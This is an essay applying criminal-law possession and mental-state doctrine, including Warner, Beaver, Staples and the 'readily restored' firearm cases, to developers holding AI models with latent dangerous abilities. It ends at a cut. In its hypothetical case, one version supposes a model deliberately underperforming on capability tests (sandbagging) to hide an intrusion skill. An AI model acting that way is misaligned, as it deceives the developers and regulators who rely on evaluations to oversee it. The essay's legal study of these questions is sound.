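# Knowing Possession and Mental-State Requirements Applied to Unrecognized AI Capabilities

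## Guilty minds, possession offenses and hidden model abilities

Criminal law usually requires proof of both what a person did and what they knew or intended when they did it. For most possession offenses, which forbid having a thing such as heroin or an unlicensed gun, the prosecution has to show that the accused knew the thing was there and knew what it was. Some regulatory offenses have no such requirement. This difference matters for trained AI models because a developer can hold a model for months without knowing everything it can do. If a law forbade holding a model with some dangerous ability, a court would have to decide how to treat a developer who had never noticed the ability.

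Few writers have discussed possession law and hidden model abilities together. The case law concerns items such as drugs, weapons and shellfish, so most conclusions drawn from it about AI models rely on analogy.

### The ladder of mental states

Lawyers call the conduct part of a crime the actus reus and the mental part the mens rea. A primer in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, gives the usual reason for requiring both, which is that punishment can take away people's liberty, so society mostly reserves it for those who deliberately did something forbidden.

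American statutes once described the guilty mind with words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly," which have no fixed meaning. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute wrote for legislatures, replaced them with four defined terms. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, a teaching text, presents the scheme as advice to lawmakers to rewrite their criminal statutes using only these four terms, so that courts will know how to read them. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), a law review article, the culpability provisions have influenced American criminal law more than any other part of the template. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* is one state statute that follows them closely.

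The four levels, from most to least blameworthy, are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Purpose means having something as one's conscious object, as when a baker mixes ground peanuts into a cake because he wants an allergic customer to fall ill. Knowledge of a result means awareness that it is practically certain. A baker who uses the peanuts only because they are cheap, but is fully aware that the customer will react, acts knowingly. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A baker is reckless if he has heard that the flour mill also grinds peanuts, thinks contamination quite possible, and sells the cake as nut-free anyway. A negligent baker never thinks about the risk, having failed to read a warning on the sack that any careful baker would have read.

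Recklessness and negligence are harder to prove than the everyday words suggest. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the baker's disregard or inattention must be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved, so an ordinary slip is not enough.

A prosecutor must prove a mental state for each material element separately, not one for the crime as a whole. An element may be a circumstance, such as the fact that a package contains cocaine, rather than a result. Knowledge of a circumstance means being aware of it. Purpose is broader, since believing or hoping that the circumstance exists is also enough. Proof of a higher level satisfies a lower one, so evidence that someone knew also establishes recklessness. If a statute names one level without tying it to a particular element, that level applies to all of them unless a contrary purpose plainly appears. If it names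 none, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness.

Under this scheme, ignorance of fact helps an accused only by showing that the required mental state was missing. An honest mistake can therefore defeat a charge that requires knowledge but fail against a charge of negligence. Ignorance of the law is generally no defense.

### Strict and absolute liability

Some offenses do not require proof of even the lowest mental state on the ladder. A public welfare offense is a regulatory crime about dangerous goods or activities, such as selling adulterated food or polluting a river, for which courts relax the mental-state requirement. For a long time, many courts either required the prosecution to prove a guilty mind or allowed it to convict a person who had done nothing careless. In 1978 the Supreme Court of Canada, deciding a pollution case against a city, recognized a category between these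 two.

Under strict liability, as the Canadian court used the term, the prosecution must prove that the accused committed the forbidden act but need not prove anything about the accused's state of mind. The accused can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable care (the due-diligence defense), and it needs to prove this only on the balance of probabilities. If the offense is selling a cake labeled nut-free that contains nuts, the prosecution doesn't have to show that the baker knew about the nuts or was careless, but he may have a defense if he bought his flour from a certified mill and had samples tested. The court put the burden of proving reasonable care on the accused because the accused is generally the only one who knows what precautions it took, which the court thought was especially true of large and complex corporations.

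Absolute liability removes the defense as well. In a 1976 Ontario speeding case, a police officer tested the driver's speedometer and found it faulty. The Court of Appeal restored the conviction anyway, because it classed speeding as an absolute liability offense.

American usage is looser. The *Model Penal Code* uses "absolute liability" for what others would call "strict liability," and limits it to minor offenses called violations and to statutes outside the Code where a legislative purpose to impose it is plain. The Canadian terms are more useful because they distinguish offenses by whether a person who took care has a defense.

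Strict liability in tort, which comes up often in debates about AI, is a rule about compensation. An essay in Tech Policy Press, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, describes Gabriel Weil's proposal to treat frontier AI development like the keeping of wild animals, so that developers would pay for the damage they caused however careful they had been. The essay points out that a criminal conviction also condemns the conduct in public and can support an order to withdraw a model or withhold a capability.

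### Why possession is an odd offense

Most crimes involve doing something, but possession is a state of affairs, such as having a gun in a drawer. *Policing Possession* (Dubber, 2001) treats it as a status rather than an act, which fits poorly with the traditional rule that criminal liability requires an act or at least a failure to act. The *Model Penal Code* addresses this problem by defining possession as an act if the person knowingly procured or received the thing, or was aware of controlling it for long enough that they could have got rid of it.

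Possession is also several steps removed from any harm. Dubber places simple possession farthest from harm because it involves only danger. Next comes possession with intent to use, then preparation to use (which the law does not punish as such), then an attempt, and finally the use. Legislatures accept this distance from harm because waiting for someone to use a bomb, for example, would mean waiting until it exploded.

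They have accepted it for many things besides bombs. When Dubber wrote, New York alone had at least 153 possession offenses, and they accounted for one in five of the prison and jail sentences that the state's courts handed down in 1998. Forbidden objects across the states include graffiti instruments, devices that speed up a taximeter and, in Louisiana, undersized catfish. Dubber, a critic of these offenses, saw them as a convenient way for police to remove people they regarded as dangerous.

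The mental state matters a great deal here, even if one doesn't share that view. Unlike assault, simple possession involves no blow and no victim, and the argument for punishment infers that a person is dangerous because the thing they keep is dangerous. Dubber finds that inference weakest under strict liability, where possessors may not even know they have the thing.

The objection is weaker against some possession laws than others. Even someone who thinks these laws are generally unfair can accept one that punishes failing to safeguard a dangerous object. An AI developer is arguably more like the keeper of a dangerous object than like a street dealer, though no court has held this. The analogy also assumes that the keeper can find out what the object is.

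### Abilities nobody specified

A chemist can identify the powder in a bag, but a trained model's abilities are much harder to identify because of how developers make models.

A language model acquires its abilities through training rather than having engineers program them in. Engineers train the model on a simple task, usually predicting the next fragment of text, using an enormous body of writing. When the model gets a prediction wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to improve its predictions. Repeated at vast scale, this process produces a system that can translate, summarize and write software, although nobody specified those skills in advance.

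In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early and influential policy paper, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called the regulatory consequence the "unexpected capabilities problem." Dangerous abilities can appear without anyone predicting or detecting them, both during development and after release. They pointed to skills that had seemed to arrive suddenly as models grew, such as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, but acknowledged a dispute over how real such jumps are. Regardless of that dispute, they argued, a general-purpose model might be good at so many tasks that testing all of them is nearly impossible.

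A latent capability is something a trained model can be made to do but that no one has yet seen it do. Elicitation means drawing it out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, lists common methods in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers can write prompts that push the model to break a task into parts, or give it a command line and access to the internet. They can sample many answers and keep the best one. They can also build the model into a program that lets it act, look at the result and try again, or have several copies criticize one another. Anderljung and colleagues include fine-tuning, which is further training on a modest amount of material about the task.

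AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about one testing configuration if it doesn't say how the testers elicited the capability. It points to work by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which differences due to elicitation on certain agentic tasks were much larger than the differences between successive model versions. *The Elicitation Game*, a study that compares elicitation methods, reports that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after the initial release.

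"Able" is therefore an imprecise word to use in a statute. Anderljung and colleagues compare a model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools she has. An unchanged model can do more when connected to a better tool, so a file a developer stored in January could fall under a prohibition by June even if nobody had altered it. Further training makes the problem worse, because the difference between revealing a skill the model nearly had, which may take only a little training, and teaching it a new one with a lot of training is a matter of degree.

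The same paper discusses the developer's state of mind only in a footnote. Anderljung and colleagues thought it was much easier to impose liability on a company that builds a narrow model to find toxic compounds, because that company intends the danger or at least foresees it. Liability is harder to impose on the developer of a general-purpose model with a dangerous ability that nobody intended.

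### The example case

The following case and the law in it are hypothetical. The law forbids possessing, without a license, a model that can break unaided into a hardened company network, meaning one whose owner has taken serious steps to secure it. The law specifies no mental state, so each of the possible rules can be tried.

A developer with no license trains a general-purpose model, and nobody there intends to make it good at intrusion. Six months later, outsiders give the model a modest amount of further training, and it then breaks into such a network with no human help. The developer knew throughout that it held the model. Versions of this case differ in what the developer did to find out about the ability and what anyone in the company knew.

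1. The developer tested thoroughly for the ability, using good prompts, tools and some further training of its own, and found nothing.
2. It ran only cheap tests: plain questions, with no tools and no further training. Those found nothing either.
3. It received a warning that the model might have the ability, and the people in charge chose not to test. How strong the warning was is left open, because some rules turn on it.
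4. One team saw signs of the ability in the course of other work. The people who decided what to do with the model never heard of them.
5. The developer tested, but the model underperformed on purpose, a behavior known as sandbagging, and its scores gave no hint of what it could do.

The model, the eventual break-in and the missing license are the same in all five versions. A defense lawyer could still dispute the facts, especially whether the model had the ability before the outsiders trained it. Because a company has no single mind, the court in version 4 must also decide whose knowledge counts as the company's, a question that would not arise with a human defendant. In version 5, the developer's ignorance comes from the model's own behavior, and it is hard to think of a parallel with drugs or guns.

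## When a person possesses something they do not know about

The developer in the example case knew it had a model but not that the model could break into a hardened network. Courts have often faced similar drug cases, in which a defendant admits having a box, a bag or a knife but denies knowing what was in or on it. No court has applied the reasoning in those cases to the hidden abilities of a trained model, so extending it to AI is an argument by analogy.

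### Control, awareness and time

Section 2.01(4) of the *Model Penal Code* covers possession by a person who "knowingly procured or received the thing possessed" or was aware of controlling it "for a sufficient period to have been able to terminate his possession." Someone who acquired a thing unknowingly is therefore covered only if they later became aware that they controlled it and then had enough time to get rid of it.

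A person can control something without physically holding it. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Drug Offences*, guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, extends possession to things that someone else is keeping, provided they remain under the accused's control. On that approach, a developer that stores its model on a rented server still controls it.

The awareness requirement protects people from liability for planted goods. Lord Diplock included it in his definition of possession in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Brooks*, a 1974 drug case, saying that people possess whatever they know to be physically in their custody or under their control. But an English judgment published by The National Archives treats a person who has merely forgotten an object as still possessing it, so the requirement would probably not protect a developer that discovered an ability and then lost track of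 the finding.

The time requirement leaves open when the period begins. In *Adams v. State*, an American drug case published by Justia, the trial judge told the jury it could convict a defendant who, after learning that a drug was a controlled substance, kept it long enough to have a reasonable chance of disposing of it legally. Adams disputed the instruction on appeal. The six months in the example case are plenty if the period begins when the developer knows it has the file, but they may not count at all if it begins only when the developer learns what the file is.

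American states disagree about what a person must know to possess something, even when their statutes use the same words. In the official commentary to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Voluntary act includes possession* (1972), the "thing possessed" is only the physical object, and knowledge of its properties is a separate question about mental state. A Hawaii decision from 2000 applied this to guns, holding that the defendant must have known about the object itself but need only have been reckless about whether it was a firearm. The New Jersey Courts' *Possession* (2018), a model jury instruction, requires a person to know what the thing is in order to possess it. The US Supreme Court's best-known case on knowledge of an object's properties, *Staples v. United States* (1994), concerned a rifle that could fire automatically.

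### Two boxes, a penknife and a false-bottomed bag

The fullest judicial discussion of hidden contents comes from the House of Lords in *Warner v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1968). In November 1966 a police officer stopped Reginald Warner's van and found one case of scent bottles and another holding 20,000 amphetamine tablets. Warner had gone to a café where he regularly collected scent from a man called Bill. The café owner told him there was a parcel from Bill under the counter, and Warner found two. He said he had assumed both held scent. The trial judge told the jury that Warner was guilty if he controlled the box and that his ignorance could only reduce the sentence, and the jury convicted him in three minutes.

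Four of the five Lords held that the drug statute required no separate guilty mind. But three of the five held that the word "possession" itself implied some knowledge, so the judge had misdirected the jury. According to Lord Pearce, possession required "knowledge only of the existence of the thing itself and not its qualities." A man who reasonably believes his heroin tablets are aspirin therefore possesses heroin, but he does not if he thinks he has something "of a wholly different nature." Lord Pearce admitted that the line between a difference in qualities and a difference in kind was a matter of degree and left it to juries, though he considered scent and tablets different in kind.

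Lord Pearce started from a strong inference that whoever possesses a closed parcel also possesses its contents. The accused could rebut it by raising a real doubt about whether he was completely mistaken about what was inside. He could not do so if he had suspected something was wrong, or if he had a right to open the parcel and did not do so at the first opportunity. A person who takes a package without examining it takes the risk that the contents are illegal, but a warehouse keeper with no right to open a customer's package would not lose this defence by leaving it closed. The Lords dismissed Warner's appeal because they thought the evidence against him so strong that a properly directed jury would still have convicted him.

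Lord Guest thought the distinction was a mistake. He could not see how someone could know he had a parcel and not possess its contents. He argued that the distinction would favor a dealer who hid drugs in a package over an innocent person who carried them openly. He also asked why, if possession required knowledge that the tablets existed, it should not require knowledge of what they were.

In *R v Marriott* (1971), the English Court of Appeal applied *Warner* to a penknife on which police had found traces of cannabis resin. Marriott knew he had the knife, but the court held that this was not enough. It quashed his conviction because the jury should have considered whether he at least had reason to know that there was some foreign substance on the blade, though he did not need to know it was cannabis.

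The Supreme Court of Canada had already given the answer that Lord Guest thought followed logically, in *Beaver v. The Queen* (1957). Louis Beaver and his brother had sold a packet of heroin to an undercover police officer. Beaver said he was helping an acquaintance cheat the buyer and believed the packet held sugar of milk, a harmless powder. The trial judge told the jury to ignore this. The Supreme Court held by three votes to two that the judge was wrong, because there was "no possession without knowledge of the character of the forbidden substance."

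Justice Cartwright, for the majority, imagined a customer who asks a druggist for baking soda, receives a sealed packet of heroin by mistake and puts it in his bathroom cupboard. On the lower court's view, a judge would have to imprison the customer for at least six months, even if he proved his innocence beyond question. Cartwright would not assume Parliament intended this unless it had used very clear words. An honest mistaken belief about the substance was enough for acquittal on a possession charge, and whether the belief was reasonable mattered only as evidence of whether the accused really held it. The dissenting judges answered that Parliament had tried to control drugs by controlling possession itself, which would fail if prosecutors had to prove what each possessor knew. Beaver won a new trial on the possession charge, but his conviction for selling stood because the statute also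 covered selling anything represented as a drug.

In *He Kaw Teh v The Queen* (1985), the High Court of Australia considered the case of a traveler who said he had not known there was heroin in his bag. Customs officers at Melbourne had found 2.788 kilograms of it under a false bottom, according to Case Judgments' *He Kaw Teh v The Queen*. The court held that the prosecution had to prove he knew it was there, according to the summary in Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *He Kaw Teh v R* (1985). Heroin under a false bottom is plainly a separate object from the bag, so a traveler who knew nothing of it would not possess it under either *Warner* or *Beaver*. The facts therefore do not test the difference between those two cases.

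### The British defense of not knowing

Lord Pearce suggested in *Warner* that Parliament should make people found with drugs guilty unless they could prove that they were unaware of what they had or had a reasonable excuse. Three years later, Parliament adopted something close to the first of these defenses in section 28 of the *Misuse of Drugs Act 1971*. The accused has a defense if he "neither knew of nor suspected nor had reason to suspect" a fact that the prosecution has to prove. Mistaking one controlled drug for another is generally no excuse, but the accused is acquitted if he can show that he had no idea, and no reason to suspect, that the substance was a controlled drug of any kind.

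Section 28 made the distinction between a thing and its qualities less important. Someone who mistakes heroin for aspirin still possesses heroin, as Lord Pearce said, but now has a defense if nothing gave him reason to suspect the truth. The words "reason to suspect" make the test partly objective, so a person who overlooked obvious signs has no defense, even though a foolish but honest belief can be enough under *Beaver*.

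The section says that the accused must "prove" these things, and in *R. v. Lambert* (2001) the House of Lords considered whether this was compatible with the presumption of innocence. Lambert had been carrying a bag containing two kilograms of cocaine and said he did not know the cocaine was there. The trial judge told the jury that Lambert had to show that he more likely than not did not know. Lord Steyn pointed out that a jury following such an instruction would have to convict the accused of an offense with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment even if it thought his story equally likely to be true or false.

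The Court of Appeal explained the Lords' decision in *Matthews, R. v* (2003). A majority of the Lords held that the Human Rights Act, which would have required a different reading of section 28, did not apply retrospectively to Lambert's trial. Most of them nevertheless said that future courts should read "prove" as "give sufficient evidence." The accused must therefore produce enough evidence to make ignorance a live issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

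A legislature could still place the heavier burden on an AI developer. In a case discussed in *Matthews*, judges upheld such a burden for people who carry a knife in public and claim a good reason. They noted that the prosecution first had to prove the person knew about the knife. They also noted that the person knew their own reason for having it, and that the maximum sentence was far below life imprisonment. A developer likewise knows it has the model, and it holds the records of its own tests. If the penalty were only a fine, a court might well accept a rule requiring the developer to prove it had no reason to suspect the ability.

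### Is an ability a thing or a quality?

Under *Warner*, not knowing that a separate object exists can prevent a person from legally possessing it, but being mistaken about the qualities of a known object cannot. How this applies to a latent capability depends on whether the capability is more like unnoticed tablets in a box or the unknown chemistry of tablets the person knows are there.

Developers store a model's connection strengths as a file of numbers called weights. A defense lawyer would compare this file to the box. The developer thought it contained a general assistant, but it also contained something that could break into company networks, which is arguably as different from a writing aid as amphetamines are from scent. The reason for the awareness requirement applies here too, because people can't decide to give up something they don't know they have, whether it is a packet under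 a false bottom or an unseen ability in a model.

The container reading is strongest if somebody put the ability in the model. Suppose a saboteur secretly altered the training data so that the model would learn intrusion. The developer would then closely resemble the shopper who doesn't know that somebody has slipped a packet into her basket. However, the developer knew about the model and was unaware only of the effect on it, whereas the shopper was unaware of the packet itself.

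A prosecutor would answer that the capability is not a second object, separate from the model. Warner could have taken the tablets out and kept the box, and Marriott could have wiped his knife. A developer can train a model to lose a skill, but this means changing the weights, many of which the model also uses for other work, and it removes no separate item. Lord Pearce's example of a hidden quality fits a model fairly well. He imagined a man who keeps a supposed Rembrandt for years until an X-ray shows it is a fake. It would be unreal, he said, to claim that the man had never possessed the painting. Elicitation, like the X-ray, reveals something about an object whose owner always knew it was there.

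The wording of the law in the example case also favors the prosecutor. It forbids possessing a model that can do a certain thing, so the forbidden object is the model, which the developer knew it had. A statute against possessing "an intrusion capability" would give the defense a stronger argument, because it would treat the ability itself as an object. Courts have to start from what the legislature prohibited, even though it would be odd for guilt to depend on that choice of words, and Lord Guest would no doubt have called this distinction metaphysics too.

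The quality reading seems better for an ability that arose in ordinary training. But Lord Pearce allowed that a big enough difference in qualities becomes a difference in kind, so the answer might depend on what the developer believed it had. A developer that knows its model is an excellent programmer, and then learns that it can also find and exploit flaws in other people's programs, has made something like the aspirin mistake. A developer that trained a small model to forecast the weather, and then learned that the model could do the same, would have a much stronger claim that it was mistaken about the kind of thing it held.

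A court that accepted the container reading might still convict. The developer had the right to look inside the model and six months to do it, which makes Lord Pearce's rule about opening the parcel relevant. That rule assumes that opening a parcel reveals its contents, but testing can miss a model's capability if the testers use the wrong prompts or tools. The developer in version 1, which tested thoroughly, did everything Lord Pearce would have asked of Warner. The developer in version 2 did something closer to a cursory check. The sandbagging model in version 5 is like a bag with a false bottom, except that nobody deliberately built in the concealment.

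### Making a thing rather than receiving it

All these defendants said they had been misled about something that came from somebody else. An AI developer made its own model, choosing the training data, paying for the computing and deciding when to stop training, so it may seem strange to compare the developer with a man who picked up the wrong parcel in a café.

The objection has some force. In *Warner*, Lord Wilberforce told juries to consider how the accused came to have the thing and what means of knowledge he had. A maker usually has better means of knowledge than a recipient, and a developer that trained its model on a great deal of writing about computer security would find it hard to call an intrusion skill a complete surprise. Judges have also long expected people in a trade to answer for their goods. In the same case, Lord Reid described an 1846 decision in which a tobacco retailer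 had to pay a £200 penalty for having 54 pounds of tobacco that the manufacturer had adulterated, although the retailer had no reason to suspect it. One of the judges in 1846 remarked that a prudent dealer would examine the goods or get a guarantee from the supplier, but a developer has no supplier who could guarantee what its own training run will produce.

Lord Reid explained that reasonable care was no excuse for such minor trade offenses. He added that there should perhaps be a defense for a defect that was "truly latent," meaning that no one could have discovered it, but the law had not developed that way. He did not think the same approach suited serious crimes, and he alone dissented from the view that Warner's offense required no guilty mind.

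However, Parliament made the section 28 defense available for production as well as possession, as Crown Prosecution Service guidance confirms, so making a drug is not treated as proof of knowing what it was. A chemist who sets out to make a legal compound and unknowingly also produces a controlled one can rely on the defense if he had no reason to suspect the result. This rarely matters in drug cases, because few people make controlled drugs by accident. It would matter much more for AI, because developers routinely build systems without being able to list their capabilities in advance.

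Charging the developer with making the model would also change the period that counts. The making ends when training ends, so a court would presumably ask what the developer had reason to suspect up to that point. Possession continues after training, so a warning three months later, as might happen in version 3, could make the developer guilty of possession without making the original training a crime. Some laws also impose separate duties that begin when a person discovers what they have.

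So having made the model weakens the developer's claim to have been surprised by a capability, but it doesn't mean the developer knew about it. Although a developer does not exactly "procure" or "receive" its own model, it is aware that it controls the file, which satisfies the alternative condition in the *Model Penal Code* definition.

### Whether the developer possesses the forbidden model

The prosecution would first have to prove that the forbidden model existed while the developer had it. If the outsiders' further training taught the model to break into networks, rather than revealing that it could nearly do so already, the outsiders made the forbidden model and the developer never possessed it. This defense does not depend on anyone's state of mind and is available in all five versions.

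Suppose the model had the ability all along. Under *Warner* and the quality reading, the developer possessed the forbidden model in every version, because it knew that it had the weights and had every opportunity to delete them. Its careful testing in version 1 would be relevant only to sentencing. Under the container reading, versions 1 and 5 are probably not possession, version 2 is doubtful, and version 3 is possession if the warning was strong enough to make the developer suspicious. Version 4 depends on whether one team's knowledge counts as the company's.

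Under *Beaver* or the New Jersey instruction, the developer in versions 1, 2 and 5 did not possess the forbidden model, because nobody there knew its character. A court in Hawaii would probably say that the developer possessed the model and then ask whether the developer had been reckless about what it could do. A defense modeled on section 28 would probably protect the developer in versions 1 and 5, while the result in version 2 would depend on whether cheap tests had given the developer reason to suspect more.

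An English court might hesitate to apply *Warner* in full to a new AI statute that did not mention mental state. Soon after *Warner*, the House of Lords held in *Sweet v Parsley* that courts should presume that every offense has a mental element unless there is a reason not to. But that presumption concerns what the developer must have known about the model, not whether it had the model. On the most natural reading of the example law, the developer possessed what the law forbids, and its defense has to be that it did not know what the model could do.

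## Knowing the features that make a thing illegal

Knowledge of character means awareness of the features that make a thing illegal. On this question, the closest case to the developer's situation is the Supreme Court's *Staples v. United States* (1994), in which the defendant knew he owned a rifle but said he did not know it could fire automatically. No court has applied the decision to an AI model, so it bears on developers only by analogy.

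### The rifle and the jury instruction

Police and federal agents searching Harold Staples's home found an AR-15, the civilian version of the military's M-16 rifle. An ordinary AR-15 is semiautomatic, firing one shot per trigger pull, while an M-16 can also fire continuously for as long as the trigger is held. The AR-15 comes with a metal stop that prevents an M-16 selector switch from turning to the automatic setting. Somebody had filed the stop off Staples's rifle and installed an M-16 selector switch, hammer, disconnector and trigger. When the agents tested the rifle, it fired more than one shot with a single pull of the trigger.

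The National Firearms Act, a federal law, makes it a crime to possess an unregistered machine gun, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The provision does not specify what the owner must know. Staples testified that the rifle had never fired automatically for him and hardly worked even as a semiautomatic, so that he often had to eject the spent casing by hand. He asked the judge to tell the jury that the government must prove he "knew that the gun would fire fully automatically." The judge refused and told the jury it was enough that Staples knew he had a "dangerous device" of a type that would alert a person to "the likelihood of regulation." The jury convicted Staples, who received five years' probation and a $5,000 fine.

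The Supreme Court reversed the decision by seven votes to two. It held that the government had to prove, beyond a reasonable doubt, that Staples knew his rifle had the features that made it a machine gun under the Act. The government did not have to prove that he knew the legal definition or, as the Court had held earlier in *United States v. Freed*, that he knew the weapon was unregistered.

Justice Thomas, writing for five of the seven, began with the presumption that a defendant must know the facts that make his conduct illegal. Congress can remove that requirement, but its silence alone does not show that it meant to. The government argued that guns are dangerous, so their owners should expect regulation and find out at their own risk whether they are complying. The Court had accepted this reasoning for narcotics in *United States v. Balint*. Thomas answered that a thing can be dangerous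 and still be an ordinary, lawful possession. About half of American homes had a gun, and in most states buying a rifle would no more alert someone to regulation than buying a car.

The government did not dispute that almost any semiautomatic can become a machine gun through modification or sometimes just through wear, and the change may not be visible from the outside. Under the government's reading, a person who inherited a gun and left it untouched in an attic could go to prison. Thomas compared this to imprisoning a driver whose car, unknown to him, began to exceed the emissions limit between inspections.

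The penalty of ten years in prison supported the same conclusion, because the early offenses that required no guilty mind mostly carried fines or short jail terms. Thomas called the holding narrow and said that it depended on the kind of device, what people could legitimately expect when dealing with it, and the punishment. He did not say that every serious crime must require knowledge, and Congress could still drop the requirement expressly.

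Justice Ginsburg agreed with the result and set out three levels of knowledge the law might require. An owner might have to know only that he has the object, that it is also a dangerous weapon, or that it also has the characteristics that bring it under regulation. The government wanted the second level, which would protect someone who mistook a machine gun for a toy. Ginsburg thought only the third would protect people whose conduct seemed innocent, because owners of ordinary guns had no reason to ask about registration.

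Justice Stevens, dissenting, argued that Congress had aimed the 1934 Act at gangsters' weapons and had not expected many people to own them innocently. Courts had convicted for decades without proof that owners knew every relevant characteristic. He found it bizarre that someone with an illegal 17.5-inch shotgun barrel should go free because he believed it measured 18 inches. He thought an easily converted semiautomatic was dangerous enough that its owner should have to check it. Thomas replied that nobody had defined which guns were easy to convert, and that such a test might cover every owner of a semiautomatic.

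Stevens's argument has some appeal for AI, because a developer is much better equipped to examine its model than most people are to examine a rifle. Thomas thought his rule would cause prosecutors little trouble, since jurors could infer knowledge from a weapon's outward signs, and firing an automatic weapon makes its nature obvious. This reasoning applies poorly to AI, because a company can use a model every day to write reports and software without it ever attempting a computer break-in.

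### Silencers and short barrels

The Court's case involved only a machine gun, and the appeals courts soon disagreed about whether its rule covered other weapons under the Act. Keeney (1996) described the split to federal prosecutors in *Department Memorandum*. Several courts had extended the knowledge requirement to silencers and short-barreled guns. Two decisions had made an exception for short-barreled shotguns, on the ground that anyone could see the illegal feature.

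The Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, then gave up the exception. In a case about a homemade silencer, he said that for every weapon under the Act, the government had to prove the defendant knew of the relevant features. Keeney, a senior Justice Department official, told prosecutors to follow this position and concede the point in pending appeals. His suggested jury instruction for shotguns required proof that the defendant knew the barrel was shorter than 18 inches or the whole gun shorter than 26, which was the result Stevens thought bizarre.

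The exception would not have helped a prosecutor in an AI case anyway. Anyone who picks up a gun can see that its barrel is short, but looking at a file of weights does not show that the model can break into a network.

### How specific the knowledge must be

The Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. X-Citement Video*, six months after *Staples*, helps show how much detail a defendant must know. The owner of a video business had sold and shipped sexually explicit films that a performer made before she turned 18. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly" shipped such films. Grammatically, "knowingly" applied to the shipping but not to the performer's age. The Court rejected that reading, under which a courier could be guilty for carrying a sealed package. It required the defendant to know that the material was sexually explicit and that the performer was a minor. Sexually explicit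 films of adults were generally lawful, so the performer's age separated legal from illegal conduct.

A general-purpose model is also lawful in itself, and only the intrusion ability makes it illegal under the example law. The reasoning in *X-Citement Video* suggests the developer must know about that ability. If the law said "knowingly possess," a prosecutor would probably have to prove more than that the developer knew it had the model.

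*McFadden v. United States* (2015) concerned a man who sold stimulants marketed as bath salts. Prosecutors charged him under a law on analogues, which are substances substantially similar to listed drugs in chemical structure and in actual or intended effects. The lower courts had required proof only that he meant people to consume the product. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors also had to prove knowledge, which they could do in two ways. They could show that he knew the substance was controlled, even if he did not know which substance it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the law.

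Both routes have a counterpart for AI. If a regulator told a developer that its model was on a list of forbidden models, the developer would have the required knowledge even if it didn't know which ability put the model there. A developer that watched its model break into a hardened network would also have the required knowledge, even if it knew of no law against possessing such a model.

Knowing only that a model is powerful and of a dangerous kind fits neither route. That is Ginsburg's second level, which the trial judge used in *Staples*. A prosecutor could still argue that it should be enough for AI. Half of American homes had guns, but few companies can train the most capable models, and those companies know that governments are interested in what the models can do. Thomas himself accepted that some classes of guns, such as machine guns and artillery pieces, are suspect enough to put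 their owners on notice, and a court might treat the most capable models similarly.

But the same models also translate documents and help with homework. Thomas wanted courts to identify a category of dangerous devices in advance, and "powerful model" is a poor category if most such models are lawful. A ban on possession might also apply to anyone who downloads a copy. A hobbyist who downloads a model without knowing that it can break into computer systems is in much the same position as the person with an inherited gun in the attic.

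If the example law carried a long prison sentence, *Staples* would therefore probably require knowledge of the particular ability. The prosecutor's argument would be much stronger if the penalty were a fine and the law applied only to companies training the largest models, because such companies could hardly say they expected no regulation.

"The particular ability" still has to be defined. Suppose a developer had seen its model break into poorly defended networks but honestly believed the model could not break into hardened ones. That developer resembles the man who thought his barrel was 18 inches long, and under Keeney's instruction the developer would have a defense. Jurors might not believe the developer, particularly if the networks the model had already entered were nearly as well defended. But the prosecution should not have to prove that the developer knew exactly how often the model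 would succeed, just as a film distributor need not know a performer's date of birth.

### Weapons that someone could restore

Legislatures sometimes define an object by what someone could turn it into. The National Firearms Act covers a weapon that shoots automatically and one that "can be readily restored to shoot" that way. A similar AI law might forbid possessing a model that someone could readily make capable of breaking into hardened networks. Such a law would weaken the defense that the outsiders in the example case taught the model a new skill. If the teaching was easy enough, the developer would have possessed a forbidden model before the outsiders began.

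The difficult word is "readily." In *United States v. One TRW, Model M14* (2006), the Sixth Circuit considered a semiautomatic rifle built from pieces of an old M-14 machine gun's cut-up receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism. The owner's expert said that making the rifle fire automatically would take two to three hours with handmade parts, or four to six hours to meet the original manufacturer's specifications. The court assumed six hours and held that this was still "readily."

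The court collected eight factors from earlier cases: time, ease, expertise, equipment, the availability of parts, expense, the extent of the changes, and whether the work would damage the weapon. It also treated "readily" as relative to the thing being repaired, so ten hours and $500 might count as a ready restoration for a car but not for a skateboard. One judge dissented because he thought four to six hours of expert work was not quick or easy in any ordinary sense.

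Other courts have accepted both shorter and longer times. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. TRW Rifle 7.62X51MM Caliber* (2006) concerned another rifle from the same maker. Federal agents had converted an identical rifle in 45 minutes with common tools. The owner's expert said they had left out a weld, which would bring the total to about two hours, and the court held that two hours was short enough. The Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Smith* (1973) concerned a Thompson submachine gun with its barrel welded shut. Reopening the barrel would take about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop, and the court upheld the conviction.

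Cost and equipment can change the result. In *United States v. Seven Misc. Firearms* (1980), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that a weapon was not readily restorable when the work required more than four hours in a suitable shop, an expert gunsmith and roughly $65,000. That was less time than in *Smith*, so a limit on hours alone would not explain the cases.

It is also unclear whether a weapon can be "restored" to a condition it was never in. The Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that the rifle in its case had once been part of a machine gun, but the Sixth Circuit doubted that a weapon must return to an earlier condition. If it must, the word would cover a model that had an intrusion skill until its developer trained it away, provided outsiders could easily bring the skill back, but not a model that had never shown the skill. A legislature that wanted to cover both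 would do better to use "converted," the word in another federal gun law.

### The ghost-gun kits

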